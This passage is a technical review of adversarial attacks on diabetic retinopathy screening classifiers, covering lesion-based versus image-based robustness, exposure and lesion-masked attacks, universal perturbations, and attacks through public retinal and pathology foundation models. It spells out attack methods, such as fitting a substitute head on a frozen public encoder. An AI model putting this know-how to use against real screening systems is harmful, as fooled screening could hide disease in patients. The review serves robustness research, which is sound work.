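All the photographs showed referable disease, so accuracy here means the share of diseased eyes that a system detected. If CNN-1 detected nearly all of them before the attack, it would have missed almost half afterwards. Michael Abràmoff, the senior researcher, similarly said of the 2017 work in the American Academy of Ophthalmology article that image-based networks classified the altered photographs as disease-free more than half the time.

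### The case that lesion detectors are harder to fool

In their report on the IDx-DR trial, Abràmoff and colleagues cite the 2018 experiment as evidence that lesion-based algorithms are more robust to small changes in an image. They suggest this may be because the detectors are partly redundant. An eye with microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates gives the system three kinds of evidence. If noise hides the haemorrhages from one detector, another may detect the exudates, and the combining model can still recommend referral.

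Each detector's small input may also help it resist attack. Under Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, noise does more harm the more pixels it covers. A small haemorrhage affects very few of the 786,432 numbers in a 512-pixel photograph. A detector window 40 pixels wide, for example, would hold only 4,800 numbers, and the haemorrhage would fill a much larger part of it. Noise of the same strength would cover fewer pixels there, so it would be less able to outweigh the haemorrhage.

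Redundancy could, however, make it easier to get a healthy eye referred. If a few detected lesions are enough for a referral, an attacker may need to fool only one detector. Shah and colleagues altered only photographs of diseased eyes, so they did not test whether attacks could cause false referrals.

Research on other kinds of images gives mixed support. Apostolidis and Papakostas describe a brain-scan experiment in which a network combined with segmentation (outlining structures in an image) estimated age much more robustly than an ordinary network. They don't say whether the researchers computed the noise separately for each network, which is the key question here.

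They also list successful attacks on segmentation networks. One attack on U-Net, a widely used segmentation network, had a 98% success rate in producing the outline the attacker wanted. Its test images included retinal photographs in which the network had to outline the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The optic disc is much larger than a haemorrhage, and U-Net had no second stage to combine several detectors, but the result shows that having to locate something doesn't necessarily make a neural network hard to fool.

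### The case that the surrogate resembled only one target

CNN-0 and CNN-1 had different architectures, but both had learned to diagnose from a whole photograph. The hybrid instead used neural detectors that had learned to recognise particular lesions in small regions, a set of filters to detect microaneurysms, and a separate model to make the final decision. CNN-0's gradient shows which pixel changes lower CNN-0's score, but there is little reason to expect the same changes to make a haemorrhage detector miss a haemorrhage.

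Ordinary image-based networks can look just as robust if they are tested only with a surrogate unlike them. Bortsova and colleagues' pretrained networks lost little performance when the surrogate was randomly initialised and had a different architecture, but failed completely when it was pretrained and shared their architecture.

The attack method may have widened the gap. The 2017 attack used 450 steps, enough that the noise could overfit to the surrogate. If the 2018 experiment used similar settings, its noise would have been poorly suited to a target as different as the hybrid. The noise still transferred to CNN-1, so it can't have been entirely specific to CNN-0.

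A difference in accuracy or in referral thresholds could also explain part of the result. Shah and colleagues describe the two designs as equally accurate in published tests, but in the 2017 experiment the image-based network had an AUC of 0.9 and the hybrid had 0.98. A more accurate system may score diseased eyes further above its threshold, so noise has to lower the scores more before the referral decision changes.

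The threshold matters even when two systems rank photographs equally well. In its laboratory test, the hybrid caught 97% of diseased eyes but also flagged 13% of people without referable disease. A system that flags people more readily will also lose fewer diseased eyes to an attack. A system that referred everyone would have lost no accuracy in Shah and colleagues' experiment. A fairer comparison would set both systems to the same false-alarm rate and include altered photographs of healthy eyes.

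Dissimilarity is the safer explanation for now because it accounts for the 0.6% loss without assuming anything special about lesion detectors. It also matches what happened when Bortsova and colleagues changed the surrogate but kept the same targets. This evidence doesn't rule out real robustness, though, and both could have contributed.

### The experiment that would separate them

A researcher could settle much of this by keeping the hybrid as the target and changing the source of the alterations:

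| Alterations computed on | Expected damage if the hybrid is robust | Expected damage if the surrogate was only dissimilar |
|---|---|---|
| An image-based network, as in 2018 | Little | Little |
| A separately trained lesion-based system | Little | Much more |
| The hybrid itself | Little | Much more |

Shah and colleagues' experiment fills only the top row, where both explanations predict the same result. Another useful experiment would compute alterations on a lesion-based system and test them on CNN-1. If the alterations barely affected CNN-1, it would look as robust as the hybrid did in 2018.

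To attack the hybrid directly, the researcher needs to know how each pixel affects the final result through every detector:

∇ₓL = Σₖ (∂L/∂dₖ) · ∇ₓdₖ

- ∂L/∂dₖ is how much the system's loss changes when the output of detector k changes.
- ∇ₓdₖ is how much that output changes when each pixel changes.

The sum favours changes that mislead several detectors at once, which an image-based surrogate has no way to find. Ordinary training software can calculate ∇ₓdₖ for the neural detectors. The microaneurysm detector and the combining model may not provide usable gradients, in which case the researcher could train small neural networks to imitate them.

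A failed attack would be weak evidence of robustness if these gradients were wrong. One check is to keep raising ε until the allowed changes are large enough to paint over every lesion. An attack that still failed would be faulty.

No one seems to have published either kind of attack on a retinal hybrid. IDx, which developed IDx-DR, doesn't release its source code, and Zbrzezny and Grzybowski write that they asked several companies to join in testing their algorithms but none agreed. An independent group could still learn a good deal by building two lesion-based systems and using one to attack the other.

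The researchers had a commercial interest in the result. Three of the 2018 paper's nine authors worked for IDx. Abràmoff is listed under the University of Iowa, but he founded the company and holds patents on autonomous diagnostic AI, as he says in The Ophthalmologist's *Ophthalmic Frontiers*. The group compared a design that IdX was selling with the design that Google had used for its own retinopathy algorithm, and computed the alterations only on the latter. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a good reason to want an independent group to fill in the missing rows of the table.

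If dissimilarity explains the result, it protects the hybrid only from attackers who choose the wrong kind of surrogate. IDx-DR's developers have described its lesion detectors in publications over almost two decades, so an attacker could easily learn which kind to build. Building it would take more work than training on the Kaggle collection, whose labels give a grade for each photograph but don't mark the lesions.

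The result may also apply less well to newer lesion-based networks. *A systematic review on deep learning techniques for diabetic retinopathy classification* (2026) describes a growing number of designs that combine lesion segmentation and diagnosis in a single framework. When a developer trains both stages together as one network, an attacker who has the weights can calculate the gradient of the diagnosis directly. The network may also learn some of the same features as an image-based surrogate, which would make a transfer attack more likely to work than it was against separately trained detectors.

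## Lesion-focused noise, exposure changes and universal patterns

FGSM and PGD add faint noise to the whole photograph, and the attacker has to compute new noise for each photograph. Other attacks confine the noise to the lesions, change the brightness so that the photograph looks badly exposed, or add the same universal pattern to every image.

All these methods transferred between different architectures in at least some tests on colour fundus photographs. But the target and surrogate shared ImageNet pretraining and a collection of retinal photographs, so the attackers knew a great deal about the target. Some universal patterns need no medical images, but the researchers who made them had the target's weights.

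### Brightness changes that imitate a bad exposure

Fundus photographs often come out unevenly lit, because light has to enter and leave the eye through the pupil and then scatters inside it. Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery*, designed an attack that looks like this everyday fault. Instead of adding noise, it multiplies the brightness of each pixel:

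x_adv = x ⊙ E

- x is the original photograph.
- E is the exposure map, with one multiplier for each number in the photograph. A multiplier of 1.2 makes a pixel 20% brighter, and 0.8 makes it 20% darker.
- ⊙ means multiplying the two grids entry by entry.

The attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to choose the multipliers that raise the loss. But if every pixel has its own multiplier, the result still looks like noise, whereas the brightness error in a badly exposed photograph changes gradually from one area to the next.

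To imitate this, Cheng and colleagues borrowed exposure bracketing, in which a photographer takes the same picture at several exposures. They made brighter and darker copies of each photograph and blended them, choosing the proportions separately at each pixel. For example, if the copies have 0.5, 1 and 2 times the original brightness, blending them in proportions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 makes a pixel 1.2 times as bright (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.2).

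Blending alone amounts to giving every pixel its own multiplier. The smoothness comes from a Laplacian pyramid, which splits each copy into layers, from fine detail up to broad areas of light and dark. The attacker blends each layer separately and adds the results together. In an evenly coloured part of the retina, the fine-detail layers are close to zero, so changing their proportions adds little grain, and most of the change in brightness has to come from the broad layers.

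The researchers also tried a more flexible version. In each layer, it computes every new pixel from a three-by-three block of neighbouring pixels in each copy, so the attacker can blur or sharpen small areas as well as brighten them.

They tested the attacks on ResNet50 and two more compact networks, MobileNet and EfficientNet. All three started from ImageNet weights and were then trained on the Kaggle EyePACS photographs. In the transfer tests, the attacker had the surrogate's weights and the true grade of each photograph, but not the target's weights. The table gives the percentage of photographs on which each attack succeeded. The last column is for an iterative version of FGSM, which could change each pixel by up to 32 grey levels.

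| Surrogate | Target | Separate multiplier per pixel | Smooth exposure | Smooth exposure with neighbouring pixels | Iterative FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | MobileNet | 45.2 | 9.5 | 84.6 | 14.3 |
| ResNet50 | EfficientNet | 45.7 | 10.9 | 81.8 | 15.2 |
| MobileNet | ResNet50 | 46.2 | 7.8 | 37.0 | 47.4 |
| MobileNet | EfficientNet | 65.7 | 8.1 | 82.9 | 21.6 |
| EfficientNet | ResNet50 | 64.0 | 9.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |
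| EfficientNet | MobileNet | 80.9 | 8.7 | 47.1 | 21.9 |

Making the exposure smooth cut the average success rate of transfer attacks from 58% to 9%. It barely affected the white-box attack, which still succeeded on at least 98% of photographs. A smooth change in brightness can therefore fool the network it was computed on, but the change that works seems specific to that network. Cheng and colleagues suggest that simple blending can't produce patterns complex enough to fool other networks.

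Using neighbouring pixels brought the average back up to 60%, but results varied widely between networks. Alterations computed on ResNet50 fooled the other two networks more than 80% of the time, while those computed on the other two fooled ResNet50 only 37.0% and 24.9% of the time. Iterative FGSM was more effective against ResNet50 with either surrogate.

The high rates also depended on the settings. With five pyramid layers instead of three, the success rate of attacks transferred from ResNet50 fell from 84.6% to 25.2% against MobileNet and from 81.8% to 29.7% against EfficientNet. Using blocks of five by five pixels reduced it to about 37% against both. The researchers could compare settings by testing them on the targets, but an attacker who can't query the target would have to guess, and a reasonable guess might give less than half the best rate.

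The successful version is also easy to see. Its average structural similarity (SSIM) to the original photographs was about 0.7 at best, compared with at least 0.97 for the simpler smooth attack. Cheng and colleagues argue that it still looks natural, and it scored better than the noise attacks on an automatic measure of image quality that doesn't use the original. A grader might mistake the result for a poor photograph, but a poor photograph may prompt a retake. The researchers did not ask graders what they would do.

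Cheng and colleagues also observed that the attack tends to overexpose the photograph, and concluded that the networks are sensitive to exposure and low contrast. Part of the 84.6% could therefore be the ordinary effect of overexposure, which can occur without an attacker. They report no control for this, such as overexposing each photograph by the same amount without using any gradient. Bortsova and colleagues ran a comparable control when they shuffled their noise to find out how much harm came from its arrangement.

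### Noise confined to the lesions

*LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of the same name that changes only the part of an image that contains the lesions. The idea is that a classifier bases its answer mainly on the lesions, so noise elsewhere makes the attack more visible without helping it much. The researchers tested it on skin images and on APTOS, the Indian collection of colour fundus photographs.

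The method works as follows:

1. A U-Net, a segmentation network, marks the lesions. Its output is a mask M, which is 1 inside the lesions and 0 elsewhere.
2. Another network, the generator G, takes the photograph and produces noise for the whole image.
3. The mask removes the noise outside the lesions: x_adv = x + G(x) ⊙ M.
4. The surrogate classifies the altered photograph, and the training program adjusts the generator's weights to make the next attempt more effective and less visible.
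5. After 50 passes through the training images, the generator can produce noise for a new photograph in a single step.

In step 4, the program adjusts the generator to minimise

−L_adv − L_CAM + 0.5 · L_LBP

- L_adv is the surrogate's ordinary classification loss on the altered photograph. The minus sign means that the generator improves as the surrogate's error grows.
- L_CAM measures how far the noise has changed the surrogate's class activation map, which shows the areas that contributed most to its answer.
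- L_LBP measures damage to the texture. It compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, records which of them are at least as bright, and checks how much this record has changed.

The class activation map is meant to help the attack transfer. If different networks rely on the same lesions, noise that shifts one network's activation away from them may do the same to another. The attacker needs the surrogate's weights, but not the target's, to train the generator.

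Li and colleagues used VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet and Inception-v3, all pretrained on ImageNet. Each served as the surrogate for attacks on the other three and on an ensemble that averaged the networks' results. On fundus photographs, the average success rate was 90.3% for five grades and 89.0% for two classes. They call the two classes "benign" and "malignant", which are not standard terms for retinopathy, and do not say which grades each contains, so the 89.0% figure may not apply to the usual referral threshold.

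These high rates are weak evidence that aiming noise at retinal lesions works. The only U-Net that Li and colleagues describe was trained on skin images to outline skin lesions. They don't mention retraining it for the retina, where lesions may be tiny red dots or scattered yellow deposits instead of one large dark patch. Elsewhere they describe the mask as coming from the classifier's attention. It is therefore unclear which parts of the fundus photographs the noise covered.

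Removing the mask lowered both the success rate and the similarity to the original images, which suggests that the mask helped. But these results are averages over skin and fundus images, so the benefit may have come entirely from the skin images.

Simpler attacks did nearly as well as LatAtk on the fundus photographs. FGSM averaged 80% for five grades, and the best of the other methods averaged 83%. On skin images, LatAtk averaged 55% and FGSM 18%. LatAtk's advantage was therefore much larger on skin images, where its U-Net had learned to find lesions.

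The size of the noise is uncertain too, because Li and colleagues give the limit as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these limits are about 2.5 and 25 grey levels. A person might notice noise at the higher limit but not at the lower one.

The success rate also seems to include photographs that the target misclassified before the attack. The paper's formula counts a success only if the surrogate classified the original photograph correctly. With VGG16 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, however, the reported rate of 93.17% corresponds to 341 of the 366 test photographs, more than the 316 originals that VGG16 had classified correctly. The figures look like simple error rates on the altered photographs, and the four networks already misclassified 13% to 18% of the unaltered ones. Those existing errors can't account for an error rate of 90%,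 but including them makes the attack look stronger than it was.

Such details can greatly affect measured success rates. Cheng and colleagues found that FGSM transferred between networks on only 8% to 15% of fundus photographs, while Li and colleagues reported 52% to 93% on five grades, despite allowing less noise. Both teams used pretrained networks and public collections, yet their FGSM results differ far more than the results for LatAtk and FGSM do within one of the studies. Success rates from different papers are therefore a poor way to rank these methods.

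### One pattern for many photographs

With a universal perturbation, the attacker doesn't have to compute anything for a new patient. In the four-pixel model used earlier to explain FGSM, darkening pixels 1 and 3 by 0.02 and lightening pixels 2 and 4 by the same amount lowers the score by 0.14 for every photograph. Anyone with a score from 0.50 to just under 0.64 loses their referral. Because every score falls equally, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, so measuring AUC alone can miss the harm from a universal pattern.

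In a deep network the gradient differs from one photograph to the next, so the attacker has to look for changes that work on many of them. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, start with a blank pattern ρ and update it using one image at a time:

ρ ← project( ρ + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x + ρ; θ), c)) )

- x is an image chosen at random from the fitting set, and x + ρ is that image with the current pattern added.
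- c is the class that the network gives to the unaltered image, so the attacker doesn't need a diagnosis.
- ε is the size of each small step, not the final limit on the noise.
- project(...) brings the pattern back within the allowed size whenever a step takes it too far.

Each update is an FGSM step. Later steps tend to undo those that help with only a few images, leaving the ones that help with many to accumulate. To force a particular answer, the attacker replaces c with that answer and reverses the sign of the step.

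In *Universal Adversarial Framework to Improve Adversarial Robustness for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, the researchers fitted such patterns to seven networks that assign all five grades to fundus photographs. Fitting each pattern took one to five passes through some of the APTOS photographs. The researchers needed the weights of the network they fitted the pattern to, but not those of the other six networks they then tested it on.

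Without an attack, the networks' agreement with the human grades averaged 0.83 out of 1. It fell to an average of 0.28 when a network was attacked with the pattern made for it, and to 0.34 with a pattern made for another network, so hiding the target's weights gave little protection overall. But the results varied widely. RegNet's agreement was still 0.73 under MobileNet's pattern, while ResNet18's fell to 0.02 under EfficientNet-B0's.

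ResNet18 averaged 0.12 across the six patterns from other networks, compared with 0.44 under its own pattern. RegNet averaged 0.53 across the six patterns from other networks. The effect therefore depended heavily on the target's own weaknesses, which an attacker could not have predicted from how well a pattern worked on the surrogate. The paper gives no limit on the size of the patterns, which may have been visible.

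Hirano and colleagues got a very different result with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces a greyscale cross-section of the retina instead of a colour photograph of its surface. They describe the task as classifying referable diabetic retinopathy, but the networks sorted scans into four other categories:

- abnormal new vessels growing from beneath the retina
- diabetic macular oedema
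- drusen, the deposits of early age-related macular degeneration
- normal

Of these, only macular oedema is a complication of diabetes, and none is a retinopathy grade.

The researchers had the networks' weights and fitted their patterns on the same 7,840 OCT scans they had used to train the networks. When no pixel could change by more than about 15 grey levels, the patterns changed between 72% and 75% of answers on new scans. Random noise of the same size changed at most about 5%. The test set had equal numbers of all four categories, so a pattern that forced the same diagnosis on every scan would change about 75% of answers, roughly as many as these patterns did. In the confusion tables for a related version of the attack, Inception-v3 assigned most scans to the category for abnormal new vessels.

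One of these patterns, fitted on Inception-v3, changed only about 2% of the answers from networks with other architectures, even though all the networks had the same training scans and ImageNet pretraining. In the same test, the figure was about 45% for skin images and 10% for chest X-rays. Hirano and colleagues suggest that universal patterns may transfer better when the images are in colour and there are more classes. This fits the strong transfer on five-grade fundus photographs, but those patterns may simply have been larger.

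### Everyday photographs in place of medical ones

Minagi and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Hirano's team, tested whether keeping patients' images private stops an attacker from fitting a universal pattern. They instead fitted patterns on 100,000 everyday photographs from ImageNet or Open Images, another public collection, and converted the photographs to greyscale for the OCT networks. An OCT classifier assigns even a picture of a dog to one of its four retinal categories. The category is meaningless, but the attacker can still use the output to calculate a gradient.

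With changes of up to about 20 grey levels, these patterns changed 40% to 60% of Inception-v3's answers on OCT scans and 60% to 70% of ResNet50's and VGG16's. Patterns fitted on medical images did better, but those fitted on everyday photographs were often enough to force a chosen answer. They made the three networks call 92% to nearly 100% of scans normal, compared with about 27% under random noise. An attacker who wanted to hide disease would need this result. Forcing a diagnosis of abnormal new vessels was less reliable and worked on only 36% to 48% of scans with ResNet50.

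The researchers expected everyday photographs to work because fine-tuning leaves much of an ImageNet network unchanged. Their OCT results support this explanation less clearly than their X-ray results do. An Inception-v3 trained from random weights had never learned from everyday photographs, yet the pattern from ImageNet photographs changed 75.3% of its answers on OCT scans, about as many as the pattern from OCT scans (74.5%). However, this test allowed changes of about 40 grey levels, and at both rates a network gives nearly every scan the same answer, so a smaller limit might have revealed a difference.

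The attacker had access to the model in all of this work, so none of it was a black-box attack in that sense. Minagi and colleagues say their method needs the target's weights because every update uses the target's gradient. They consider this a minor obstacle, since some developers publish their medical networks and hospitals that develop a network together may share its weights. This is true of some research models, but a company that sells screening software has good reason to keep its weights private, and an outsider with only everyday photographs could not use this method to attack it.

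Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, describe an attack that needs no weights, gradients or surrogate model, but again requires medical images. Their program adds a random wave-like pattern to the current perturbation and submits the altered scans to the target. If the target's total confidence in its original answers falls, the program keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting the same wave, then moves on to another.

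| Study | Images attacked | Target's weights | What the attacker used to fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Universal Adversarial Framework* | Colour fundus photographs | Not needed in the tests between networks | Fundus photographs and a surrogate's weights |
| Hirano and colleagues | OCT scans | Needed, except in the transfer tests | OCT scans |
| Minagi and colleagues | OCT scans | Needed | Everyday photographs |
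| Koga and Takemoto | OCT scans | Not needed | 800 OCT scans and the target's confidence scores |

Koga and Takemoto altered new OCT scans by up to about 20 grey levels, which changed 44.9% of Inception-v3's classifications, 69.3% of ResNet50's and 75.1% of VGG16's. When they aimed for a diagnosis of abnormal new vessels, they succeeded on 92% to 98% of scans. When they aimed for "normal", they succeeded on 25% to 29%, about the share that the networks classified as normal under random noise, so the attack was not effective at hiding disease.

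It also might need up to 8 million answers from the target, because the program ran for up to 5,000 rounds and could test two patterns on 800 scans in each. Koga and Takemoto argue that this matters little because the attacker only has to compute the pattern once. But each answer has to include a confidence score for the original class, which a product that returns only "detected" or "not detected" would not provide. The researchers left that harder case to future work.

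An attacker might have no weights, no medical images and no access to the target's answers. In the closest test of this case, Zhang, Sang and colleagues found that a pattern computed on a public ImageNet network also fooled networks fine-tuned from it on pets and cars. None of these retinal studies tried a comparable test, which would fit a pattern on the public network using everyday photographs, add it to fundus photographs and submit them to a separately fine-tuned screening classifier.

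## Vision transformers and shared retinal foundation models

Minagi and colleagues needed the target's own weights to fit a universal pattern. Some developers, however, build their classifiers on weights that anyone can download. They adapt a foundation model, a large network trained on a huge collection of images for no single task, to detect a particular disease. Most foundation models for images are vision transformers, which work differently from the convolutional networks in the experiments so far.

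If many screening classifiers are built on the same public foundation model, an attack computed on that model might work against all of them. In a test on tissue slides, a noise pattern fitted on one foundation model also badly degraded the performance of six others. No one appears to have published a similar test on a retinal foundation model.

### How a vision transformer reads a photograph

In a convolutional network, only the later layers combine information from distant parts of the retina. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches and can relate any patch to any other from the first layer.

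RETFound, a widely used retinal foundation model, follows the standard design. According to *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, it has about 300 million weights and takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, in patches 16 pixels wide. That makes 196 patches, each containing 768 numbers. A typical vision transformer processes them as follows:

1. It converts each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds a code for the patch's position.
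2. It adds one extra token, the class token, which will summarise the whole image.
3. It passes the tokens through a series of blocks. In each block, a step called self-attention updates every token using all the others.
4. A small final layer, the head, turns the class token into a diagnosis.

In its simplest form, self-attention calculates a new value zᵢ for token i as a weighted average:

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

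- vⱼ is the information that token j contributes.
- aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j. For each i, these weights add up to 1.

The network recalculates the weights aᵢⱼ for every photograph. Noise can therefore change both the information in a patch and how much that patch affects the rest of the image.

### One encoder, many classifiers

*A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* (2023) introduced RETFound, a model trained on 1.6 million unlabelled retinal images. Its developers hid about three-quarters of the patches in each image and trained the network to reconstruct them, so nobody had to grade the images. About 904,000 of the images were colour fundus photographs, and roughly 10% of those came from EyePACS, the source of the Kaggle collection, according to *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*.

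The result is an encoder, which turns a photograph into a list of 1,024 numbers but does not grade retinopathy. To build a classifier, a developer adds a head and trains it on graded photographs. The developer can freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, or fine-tune it along with the head.

Adapting RETFound takes far fewer labelled photographs than training a large network from random weights. *RETFound-enhanced community-based fundus disease screening* reports that a team in Shanghai adapted it for community eye screening with 7,560 photographs covering diabetic retinopathy, two other conditions and healthy eyes. RETFound's weights are free for ophthalmological research, according to *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025).

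Developers have other encoders to choose from, and not all of them are transformers. FLAIR, which learned from retinal photographs paired with descriptions of disease, uses a ResNet-50 as its image encoder, according to *Evaluation of Clinically Steerable Retinal Image Generation from Foundation Model Latent Spaces* (2026). General-purpose encoders can also work better than retinal ones. When Restrepo and colleagues froze image-only encoders and trained simple heads to detect referable retinopathy, the general encoders averaged an AUC of 0.850, compared with 0.697 for the ophthalmic group, which included RETFound. An attacker guessing a product's encoder therefore can't assume that it is RETFound.

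### What a public encoder gives the attacker

A frozen encoder leaves very little of the target hidden. With a simple head, the classifier's score is

s = σ(w · B(x) + b)

- B(x) is the list of 1,024 numbers that the public encoder produces for photograph x.
- w is a list of 1,024 weights in the head, and b is one further number.
- σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

An attacker who downloads RETFound has about 300 million of the target's weights and lacks only the 1,025 numbers in the head, so the attacker can calculate exactly how any noise will change B(x). If the noise changes B(x) by Δ, the total inside the brackets changes by w · Δ.

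An attacker who doesn't know w can try to make Δ as large as possible, much as Arakelyan and colleagues did with public backbones. But a large Δ may barely affect the score if it points in a direction to which the head gives little weight, or may push the score the wrong way, making a diseased eye more likely to be referred. The attacker can do better by training a substitute head on the Kaggle photographs. Two heads trained for the same task on the same encoder should often rely on similar features, in which case the attack would be almost white-box.

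A substitute head also takes little compute to train. *Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* (Gong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a single consumer graphics card for all its experiments with frozen encoders.

Fine-tuning RETFound's encoder makes it match the attacker's copy less closely, but may also improve its performance. Gong and colleagues compared encoders pretrained on ImageNet in different ways. Those trained to reconstruct hidden patches, as RETFound was, performed worse than the others when frozen, but partial fine-tuning closed much of the gap.

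Research on everyday images suggests that fine-tuning may not be enough to stop an attack. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked models that developers had fine-tuned from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public network for outlining objects. The attacker had SAM but did not know the new task or its training images. The researchers note that the gradients of the public and fine-tuned models can point in very different directions, so noise that works best against one may work poorly against the other.

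To allow for this, their attack first uses everyday images to find a universal pattern that disrupts SAM and can be adapted to a new image in a few steps. Then, while adapting the pattern, it adds random variation to the gradient calculation to imitate the unknown effects of fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues report that the method caused errors in a range of fine-tuned models.

The evidence for simpler encoder attacks is mixed. *Task Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) gives an example in which noise aimed at the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder, disrupted both classification and segmentation of the same image. But *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) reports that researchers had hardly tested whether attacks that only push SAM's features apart also work on models built from it.

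The attacker still has to know which encoder the target uses. A developer may publish this, and an outsider can sometimes work it out. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (2024) describes a method that scores a list of candidate encoders against a service and identifies one only if its score clearly stands out. The researchers used it to identify the image encoder inside LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. They then used that public encoder to create images that looked like harmless mosaics but made LLaVA produce false medical information. They have not shown that this works on a screening product that returns only "detected" or "not detected".

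### Do attacks transfer between transformers?

An attacker with full access can defeat a retinal transformer as thoroughly as a convolutional network. In *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification*, Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022) fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on ImageNet to distinguish eyes with any retinopathy from healthy ones in the APTOS photographs. It was 97.64% accurate on unaltered photographs. PGD reduced its accuracy to zero with ε = 0.01, and a stronger version of PGD needed only ε = 0.003. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, these limits are about 2.5 and 0.8 grey levels.

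In 2026, Curl and colleagues tested transfer with four convolutional networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3) and three transformers (ViT-B/16, DeiT and Swin). They ran seven attacks at five noise limits on tissue, skin, chest X-ray and retinal images. The retinal images came from RetinaMNIST, a small public collection. The table shows average success rates across all four kinds of image.

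| Surrogate and target | Success rate when they were different networks |
|---|---|
| Both convolutional | 72.0% to 82.4%, depending on the pair |
| Both transformers | 91.1% to 93.4%, depending on the pair |

They conclude that someone with access to any one transformer could attack others with more than 91% success. Their experiment doesn't support this for retinal screening, because the networks weren't trained on medical data. They don't explain how networks trained to recognise everyday objects assigned retinopathy grades.

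This is a serious problem because Curl and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, appear to have counted as successes images that the target would have misclassified anyway. A network that guessed at random among five equally common grades would be wrong 80% of the time. Even trained networks can do badly on these images. *ORViT-DR* (2026) reports an accuracy of 57% on RetinaMNIST for a model designed for the task, so an attack that did nothing would appear to succeed on 43% of photographs.

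The results also barely depended on the amount of noise. When the limit rose from 2 to 32 grey levels, the average success rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for attacks between different convolutional networks, and between 91.4% and 92.8% for attacks between different transformers. Curl and colleagues infer that the amount of noise has little effect on success. But in Bortsova and colleagues' retinal experiment, stronger noise did far more damage until the effect levelled off. A high error rate before the attack would explain the flat results more simply, and could also account for some or all of the gap between transformers and convolutional networks.

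The retinal images were poorly suited to the test. Curl and colleagues describe RetinaMNIST as greyscale OCT scans, but according to *MedMNIST v2* (2021), the collection's documentation, it contains 1,600 colour fundus photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy. Its makers shrank each photograph to 28 by 28 pixels, so each pixel covers a block of about 62 by 62 in the original. Curl and colleagues enlarged the images to 224 by 224, but this can't restore the small lesions that separate one grade from the next.

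Curl and colleagues did not test whether attacks transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, in either direction. Almalik and colleagues cite earlier studies that found little transfer between the two families. Replacing a DenseNet-121 with a transformer might therefore hinder an attacker who uses a convolutional surrogate, but an attacker can train or download a transformer too. Whether transformers are generally harder to fool is still disputed, according to *AMGAA*, a paper on attacking them.

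### One pattern against seven pathology models

The strongest evidence about medical foundation models comes from microscope images of tissue. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted a universal pattern on the pathology model UNI2-h and tested it on six others. All seven were vision transformers. They froze each model's encoder and trained a simple head on it to sort small images of tissue from bowel cancer patients into nine types.

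Fitting the pattern on 900 images took about 13 minutes on one graphics card. The program made UNI2-h's features for the altered images as different as possible from those for the originals, without using any diagnoses. It also randomly masked parts of the image and left out some of the attention calculations to keep the pattern from fitting UNI2-h too closely. Without these two measures, the pattern did more damage to UNI2-h and less to the other models.

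| Model attacked | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h (used to fit the pattern) | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.4% | 48.7% |

Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so the damage came from the structure of the pattern. Wang and colleagues' classifiers worked well before the attack, unlike those of Curl and colleagues, so the Wang result is much easier to trust.

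The attack transferred between models that did not share weights. Different organisations had trained UNI2-h, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath on different large collections of slides. However, one company made two of the seven models and another made three, so they were not all independent.

The pattern also worked on two convolutional networks. On a separate collection of tissue images, it cut KimiaNet's accuracy from 92.8% to 46.9% and CSCO's from 83.1% to 20.0%. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, a 2025 preprint, had predicted that convolutional networks would require small changes to the method. These results are better evidence of transfer between the two families than anything in Curl and colleagues' study, although they show transfer in only one direction.

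Curl and colleagues' pooled attack, which succeeded 92% of the time, seems to have included the target among its surrogates. Wang and colleagues tested pooling properly, by keeping some models out of the pool. Their attack switched at random between the pooled models every eight steps, and it damaged those models more than the ones outside the pool. As the pool grew, the attack became more consistent against outside models but less damaging to each model inside. An attacker who isn't sure which encoder a target uses could therefore benefit from pooling, but less than a test that includes the target would suggest.

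The noise could change each pixel by up to 20 grey levels, about eight times the limit Bortsova and colleagues used in the main retinal experiments. Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but they also mention clear visual changes in another set of tissue images. They did not test whether pathologists would notice the changes.

Damage to small images did not always affect the final diagnosis equally. Wang and colleagues fitted another pattern on the image encoder inside SlideChat, a system that answers questions about whole slides. SlideChat's accuracy across all diagnostic tasks fell from 54.2% to 49.1%, but its accuracy on one of those tasks, predicting a breast cancer's oestrogen receptor status, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%.

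### The retinal case is untested

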